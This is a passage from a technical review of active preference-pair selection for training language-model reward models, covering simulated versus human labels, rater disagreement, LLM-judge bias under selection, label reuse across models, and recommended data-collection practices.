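The training methods also differ. DeepMind's separate reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, so a well-chosen label also improves training on many other pairs. In DPO, a label directly trains the model only on its own pair. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a separate reward model but could not make it competitive.

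Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that modern language models already know so much, and write such varied answers, that random pairs are informative enough. The DeepMind result counts against this as a general rule, because selection still helped a model larger than any they tested. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method.

### Simulated and stored labels

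Neither experiment used live human raters. In DeepMind's simulator, the probability of a choice depends only on the rewards of the two answers, so the labels couldn't reflect fatigue, position effects, strategic answers or disagreements between raters with different tastes. The labels also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the reward model's assumption about how choices arise was correct.

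Asghari and colleagues defend the simulator by arguing that it is much larger than the models they trained, so its preferences are more complex than those models can represent. This makes the task more realistic, but it doesn't make the simulator's mistakes resemble a person's.

The Anthropic HH experiments come closer because people supplied the labels, but they did so before the program selected any pairs. The stored labels contain ordinary human inconsistency, including any extra carelessness on close pairs. They can't show how a rater behaves when the program sends her one close pair after another. The program can also choose only from pairs already labelled.

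*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several methods on simulated control tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. In the main experiments, the label always favoured the sequence of actions with the higher total reward. In a test with stored, crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

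The tasks didn't involve language. No method predicted the human labels well, so the labels may have been too noisy for any selection rule to help. The paper's own method also assumes a single annotator, while the labels came from many. Still, the result suggests that an advantage measured with artificial labels may not hold with human ones. None of these studies randomly assigned live raters to either selected or random pairs of model answers.

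## What carries over to labels for language models

Raters compare two options, much as shoppers do in a conjoint interview, but developers collect and use the answers differently. Some failures of the older methods therefore get worse with preference labels, and others matter less.

### How the settings differ

A reward model usually pools many people's answers, unlike a conjoint interview. As Liu and colleagues point out, the developer therefore first has to decide whose preferences to estimate. The target could be an average over everyone, the preferences of one group, those of each individual, or a compromise that works across groups.

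Chatbot answers are also harder to describe than products, because nobody has listed their features. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model give reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as acidity for wines and conciseness for chatbot answers. They also represented each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. The named dimensions captured 15% to 17% of the variation in these numbers for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. A short feature list therefore describes little of a text, though it may still cover what raters care about, because much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone.

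A language model's answers change as it trains, unlike the calibrated items in a test maker's bank. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote new answers at every step, so early labels may apply to answers it no longer gives.

Developers may also keep the labels and train other models on them, whereas a test maker has no similar use for a candidate's answers after scoring them.

### When raters disagree

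An analyst can ignore how a program chose its questions if the response model is correct and every answer stays in the analysis. The model is rarely correct when labels are pooled across raters, because raters' tastes differ.

Suppose half the raters like detail and choose the more detailed of two answers 95% of the time. The other half prefer brevity and choose the more detailed answer 27% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of 3 and −1. Together, the two groups choose the detailed answer 61% of the time, a log-odds of 0.45. If the difference in detail is half as large, each group's log-odds also halve, to 1.5 and −0.5, and together they choose the detailed answer 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.40.

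A reward model with a single weight for detail would have a weight of 0.45 if the program selected only the larger differences, but 0.79 if it selected only the smaller ones. Neither more labels nor a more flexible reward function would resolve this. If three answers are evenly spaced in detail, the pooled log-odds are 0.40 for each step and 0.45 for both steps together, but the Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds for both steps together to be the sum of the two, 0.79.

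This happens even if every label comes from a new rater. If a rater's own labels also determine which pair she sees next, the pooled estimates can suffer from the selection bias that Hauser and Toubia found among shoppers. For example, most labels on length might come from people who dislike long answers. A developer can avoid this bias by giving each selected pair to a randomly chosen rater, so that raters' tastes don't affect which pairs they see.

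Liu and colleagues cite research showing that ignoring differences between raters can bias reward estimates. They also warn that statistical inference must account for adaptive collection and for errors in the model. It is harder to say how large the resulting bias would be in a deep reward model, because the measurements come from conjoint studies. Developers can reduce the bias by modelling groups of raters separately and keeping every label that influenced the selection.

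### When a judge's errors stop cancelling out

Before using an LLM judge, a developer can check its labels against those of people. Du and colleagues explain that a judge can pass this check and still give misleading results once a program starts selecting pairs, because its errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not over the selected ones.

Suppose one answer in every pair is one unit more detailed, and people choose it 70% of the time. The judge chooses it 80% of the time for casual questions and 60% of the time for technical ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge's overall rate is also 70%, which matches people's. But if 90% of the selected pairs are casual, the judge chooses the more detailed answer 78% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels would give detail a weight of 1.27 instead of 0.85.

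Du and colleagues measure the problem with a residual term. Let δ be the judge's probability of choosing the first answer minus people's, and x the difference in features. The residual b is the average of δx, and selection changes it as follows:

b(selected) = b(ordinary) + average of (ω − 1)δx over ordinary pairs.

Here ω is how many times as common a kind of pair is in the selection as it is ordinarily. In the example, ω is 1.8 for casual questions and 0.2 for technical ones. The residual over ordinary pairs is 0, and over the selected pairs it is

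0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) × (−0.1) = 0.08.

A stricter check would test whether people choose an answer 80% of the time when the judge gives it an 80% chance. The judge in the example would fail this check. But a judge that gives one answer in every pair a 70% chance would pass if people chose that answer 80% of the time in half the pairs and 60% of the time in the other half, and it would still be wrong about a selection drawn mainly from one half.

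#### Choosing pairs that separate taste from bias

Du and colleagues' remedy, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, models the judge's log-odds as the human difference in reward plus a term for the judge's bias. It then selects pairs that help to tell the two apart. With one reward weight and one kind of bias, the useful information is

A − C²/D,

where A is the apparent information about the reward weight, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how closely their effects coincide.

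Suppose 100 judge labels provide 0.25 units of information each, for pairs that differ by one unit of detail. If the bias always favours the more detailed answer, A, C and D are all 25, and the useful information is 25 − 25²/25 = 0. We can estimate only the sum of the reward and the bias from these labels. If the bias favours the more detailed answer in half the pairs and the other answer in the rest, C is 0 and all 25 units are useful. Showing each kind of pair in both orders likewise makes C 0 for position bias.

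The researchers tested the method on archived human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with labels from 17 judges. They measured regret, which is how far a model based on the labels would fall short of the best one according to preferences estimated from other human labels. The matched design in the table corrects for the judge's bias in the final estimates but not when selecting pairs.

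| How the pairs were selected | Regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| By entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The new method's regret was 29.1% lower than the matched design's. It predicted people's choices only very slightly better than random selection did, with about one more correct prediction in 2,000. Selecting by entropy did worse than collecting no new labels.

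The method also needs earlier data to estimate the judge's biases. In the Chatbot Arena test, it used 8,575 comparisons labelled by both people and judges, which don't count towards the budgets for new labels. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind, the matched design did better than the new method when earlier data were scarce. The two did about equally well with roughly 960 earlier observations, and the new method did better with twice as many. A developer with a new judge therefore needs human labels on a broad sample of pairs before adjusting the selection for bias.

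### Measuring accuracy on ordinary pairs

Adaptive pairing inflated the reported reliability of essay judgments because it left out most comparisons between essays far apart in quality. A reward model's accuracy can mislead in a similar way if the developer measures it on selected pairs.

Suppose a reward model predicts 90% of labels correctly on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. If 70% of ordinary pairs are clear, its accuracy on ordinary pairs is 81%. The same model scores 66% on a test set in which 80% of the pairs are close, and 88.5% on a test set chosen by a rule that favours large gaps, in which 95% of the pairs are clear. All three figures are correct, but only the 81% describes the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

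The remedy carries over by analogy from essay marking, where a second group of examiners judges the essays independently. The developer draws some pairs at random, has new raters label them and never trains on them. With 400 such pairs and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. Having two raters label each pair also shows how accurate a reward model can be. If, for each pair, 80% of raters would choose the same answer, two raters agree 68% of the time, and even a perfect reward model matches only 80% of the labels.

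### Steering and inconsistency

Raters may have motives beyond reporting what they like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they approved of. Assigning selected pairs to random raters at least keeps a rater from using her labels to get more pairs on her favourite subject.

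Disagreement on close pairs is harder to interpret, because it can come from carelessness, indecision or taste. Showing raters some pairs twice helps to separate these causes. Suppose 60% of labels on a pair favour answer A. If every rater is undecided and chooses A 60% of the time, a rater who sees the pair again will repeat her choice 52% of the time, and two raters will also agree 52% of the time. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two raters still agree 52% of the time, but each rater always repeats her own choice.

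A developer can therefore show some pairs twice to the same rater, several days apart, and once to somebody else. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes, and the developer needs a better model of the raters. If raters are less consistent on close pairs than the reward model predicts, the program is probably collecting too many labels on those pairs.

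### Using selected labels for another model

Research on text classification and similar tasks gives reasons for caution about reusing labels selected for one model to train another. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested this by having one model select the examples to label and training a different model, the successor, on them. According to *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), the successor can do no better than it would with random examples, or even do worse. Even models of similar size can differ too much. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that the language models BERT and ELECTRA were not interchangeable for selecting data on one of its tasks.

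Melikidze and colleagues tested whether the same preference pairs suit different training methods. They used each set of labels to train a language model directly with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| How the pairs were selected | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
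| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Small Qwen model against large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest possible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The Qwen rule always pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's answer as better, so it isn't adaptive. It was the best rule for DPO and the worst for the reward model. Its results also fell sharply under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the pairs always come from the same two models.

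The last two rules in the table, by contrast, stayed among the best under IPO and SimPO. Random pairs also did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only when there were many pairs. So a dataset's value depends on the training method as well as the labels.

All the language models and reward models in the comparison started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and an LLM judge supplied the labels. The experiment supports reusing varied pairs with another training method, but it doesn't show that a different model would benefit. A developer who plans to reuse labels can test this by training the new model once on the selected pairs and once on an equal number of random ones, then comparing the results.

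### Short interviews with a single user

The closest match to conjoint analysis is a chatbot that asks one user a few questions before choosing an answer for them. It doesn't pool different people's tastes, and the candidate answers stay the same throughout the interview.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called UserAlign. For example, when someone asks what to cook for dinner, a language model writes 20 suggestions, and UserAlign represents each as a list of 64 numbers. It starts with a wide range of possible weights on those numbers. Each comparison pairs the best suggestion under the current estimate of the weights with the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights still considered possible. UserAlign can stop once that margin is small enough.

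Like the original polyhedral method, UserAlign treats every choice as correct and rules out all the weights that contradict it. A user who errs 10% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten comparisons. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear, stable preferences during a short task. In simulations where users made random errors, UserAlign still did better than a version that allowed for errors, because that version took too long to narrow down the weights. An error may also do less harm here than in a conjoint study, since the program only has to find a good suggestion among 20 and doesn't need accurate weights.

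The researchers then tested the method with 960 people, randomly assigning them to UserAlign or to random pairs, with the same number of comparisons in both groups. Each participant then compared the answer chosen by their assigned method with the model's standard one, without knowing which method had chosen it. The table gives the share who preferred the chosen answer when they followed their own tastes.

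| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Most of the benefit came from asking for any comparisons at all. Without them, a food suggestion picked at random from the pool beat the standard answer only 43.8% of the time. Adaptive selection added about nine points after ten comparisons, but with 120 people per group, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. When participants played an assigned character, the figures were 89.2% with adaptive selection and 78.3% without it, a significant difference.

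This is a test of adaptive selection with live participants, but it doesn't show that the same selection would improve a pooled reward model. The users' motives also differ from those of hired raters, because in ordinary use someone who receives the chosen answer has little reason to misreport what she likes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' method comes closer to estimating partworths because its dimensions have names that people can understand. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the method estimated each person's weights from 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted the same person's other choices more accurately than the same number of random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

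Some participants could also correct the program's conclusions about their tastes. When they could only accept or remove a conclusion, their corrections raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't raise it for films. Participants still clearly preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films, so a user's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it predicts better. The questions weren't adaptive, and Wojtowicz and colleagues name adaptive selection as a next step. They didn't run the experiment on chatbot answers, where the named dimensions captured least.

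### Training raters to fit the model

A developer could train raters to fit the response model rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with people comparing routes in a simple delivery game. A route lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught everyone these rewards and therefore knew what the labels should reveal.

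People might judge a section of a route by the points it collects, which the researchers call partial return. They might instead judge it by regret, meaning how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal could win on partial return and lose on regret. The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other in three ways:

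| Intervention | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Show each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant shift towards either rule |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant shift towards either rule |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Significant shift towards partial return only |

Labels that fitted a rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. Training people to use partial return made their labels fit that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed worse than the ones learned from untrained people's labels. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training in partial return carried over. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

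Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the training changes how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward. That is plausible in a game whose rewards the researchers have just taught. But a rater comparing chatbot answers brings her own values, and there are no known correct values to check them against. If the developer teaches her to judge answers only by factual accuracy, her labels may become more consistent because she has stopped reporting that she finds one answer condescending. The reward model then learns the developer's instructions more accurately but her preferences less accurately.

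The paper itself gives grounds for this objection, since it describes labels as survey measurements that depend on the question and the interface, and cites evidence that raters interpret the same principles differently. The three rules also coincide for most current language-model training, where a rater judges a single response, so the experiments apply mainly to longer tasks. Explaining what the question means is good practice, but before teaching raters how to weigh the answers, a developer should compare trained and untrained raters on the same random pairs and check whether training changes their preferences as well as their consistency.

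### Recommended practice

Developers can adopt several of these safeguards now, although the evidence for them varies.

| Practice | What it helps with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Include a random share of pairs | Selection bias and misleading accuracy | Inference from conjoint and essay studies |
| Record each pair's chance of selection | Later correction and reuse | Inference from the same studies |
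| Assign selected pairs to random raters | Differences in taste, and steering | Inference from conjoint studies |
| Show pairs in both orders | Position bias | Experiments with LLM judges |
| Repeat some pairs | Telling noise from taste | A small study of consistency; inference for adaptive selection |
| Allow for judge bias in selection | Errors that no longer cancel out | Simulations and archived human choices |
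| Choose questions adaptively for one user | Finding a suitable answer quickly | A randomised experiment with live participants |

Spending 10% of the budget on random pairs loses only about 5% of the information if a selected label is twice as informative as a random one. At least some of those pairs should stay out of training so they can serve as the accuracy test.

Recorded selection probabilities let an analyst reweight the labels to represent ordinary pairs. A pair that was five times less likely to appear than under random selection counts five times as much. This works only if every pair had some chance of selection, and the labels lose less of their value when selection is closer to random. Suppose a prompt has 120 possible pairs, and the program picks the pair it ranks highest 80% of the time and draws one at random otherwise. After reweighting, each label on the top-ranked pair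 counts for about 0.01 and every other label for 5, so the data are worth little more than the random fifth alone. If the program instead made the more promising half of the pairs twice as likely to be selected as the rest, the reweighted labels would keep about 89% of their value. The record should also include the unselected answers, the order on the screen, the rater and the model version.

None of this replaces a trial with real people, which neither Zhao and Jun nor Du and colleagues ran. It would randomly assign raters to label either selected or random pairs, with the same total budget for labels and computing. The developer would train several models on each set of labels, because a single run can collapse by chance. Other people would then compare the models' responses to new prompts without knowing which labels each model was trained on. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with a probability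 of 80% takes about 780 independent comparisons. Paying the people need not be the main obstacle. Pădurean and colleagues paid 960 participants $1.80 each for a session of about seven and a half minutes, or roughly $1,700 in all.
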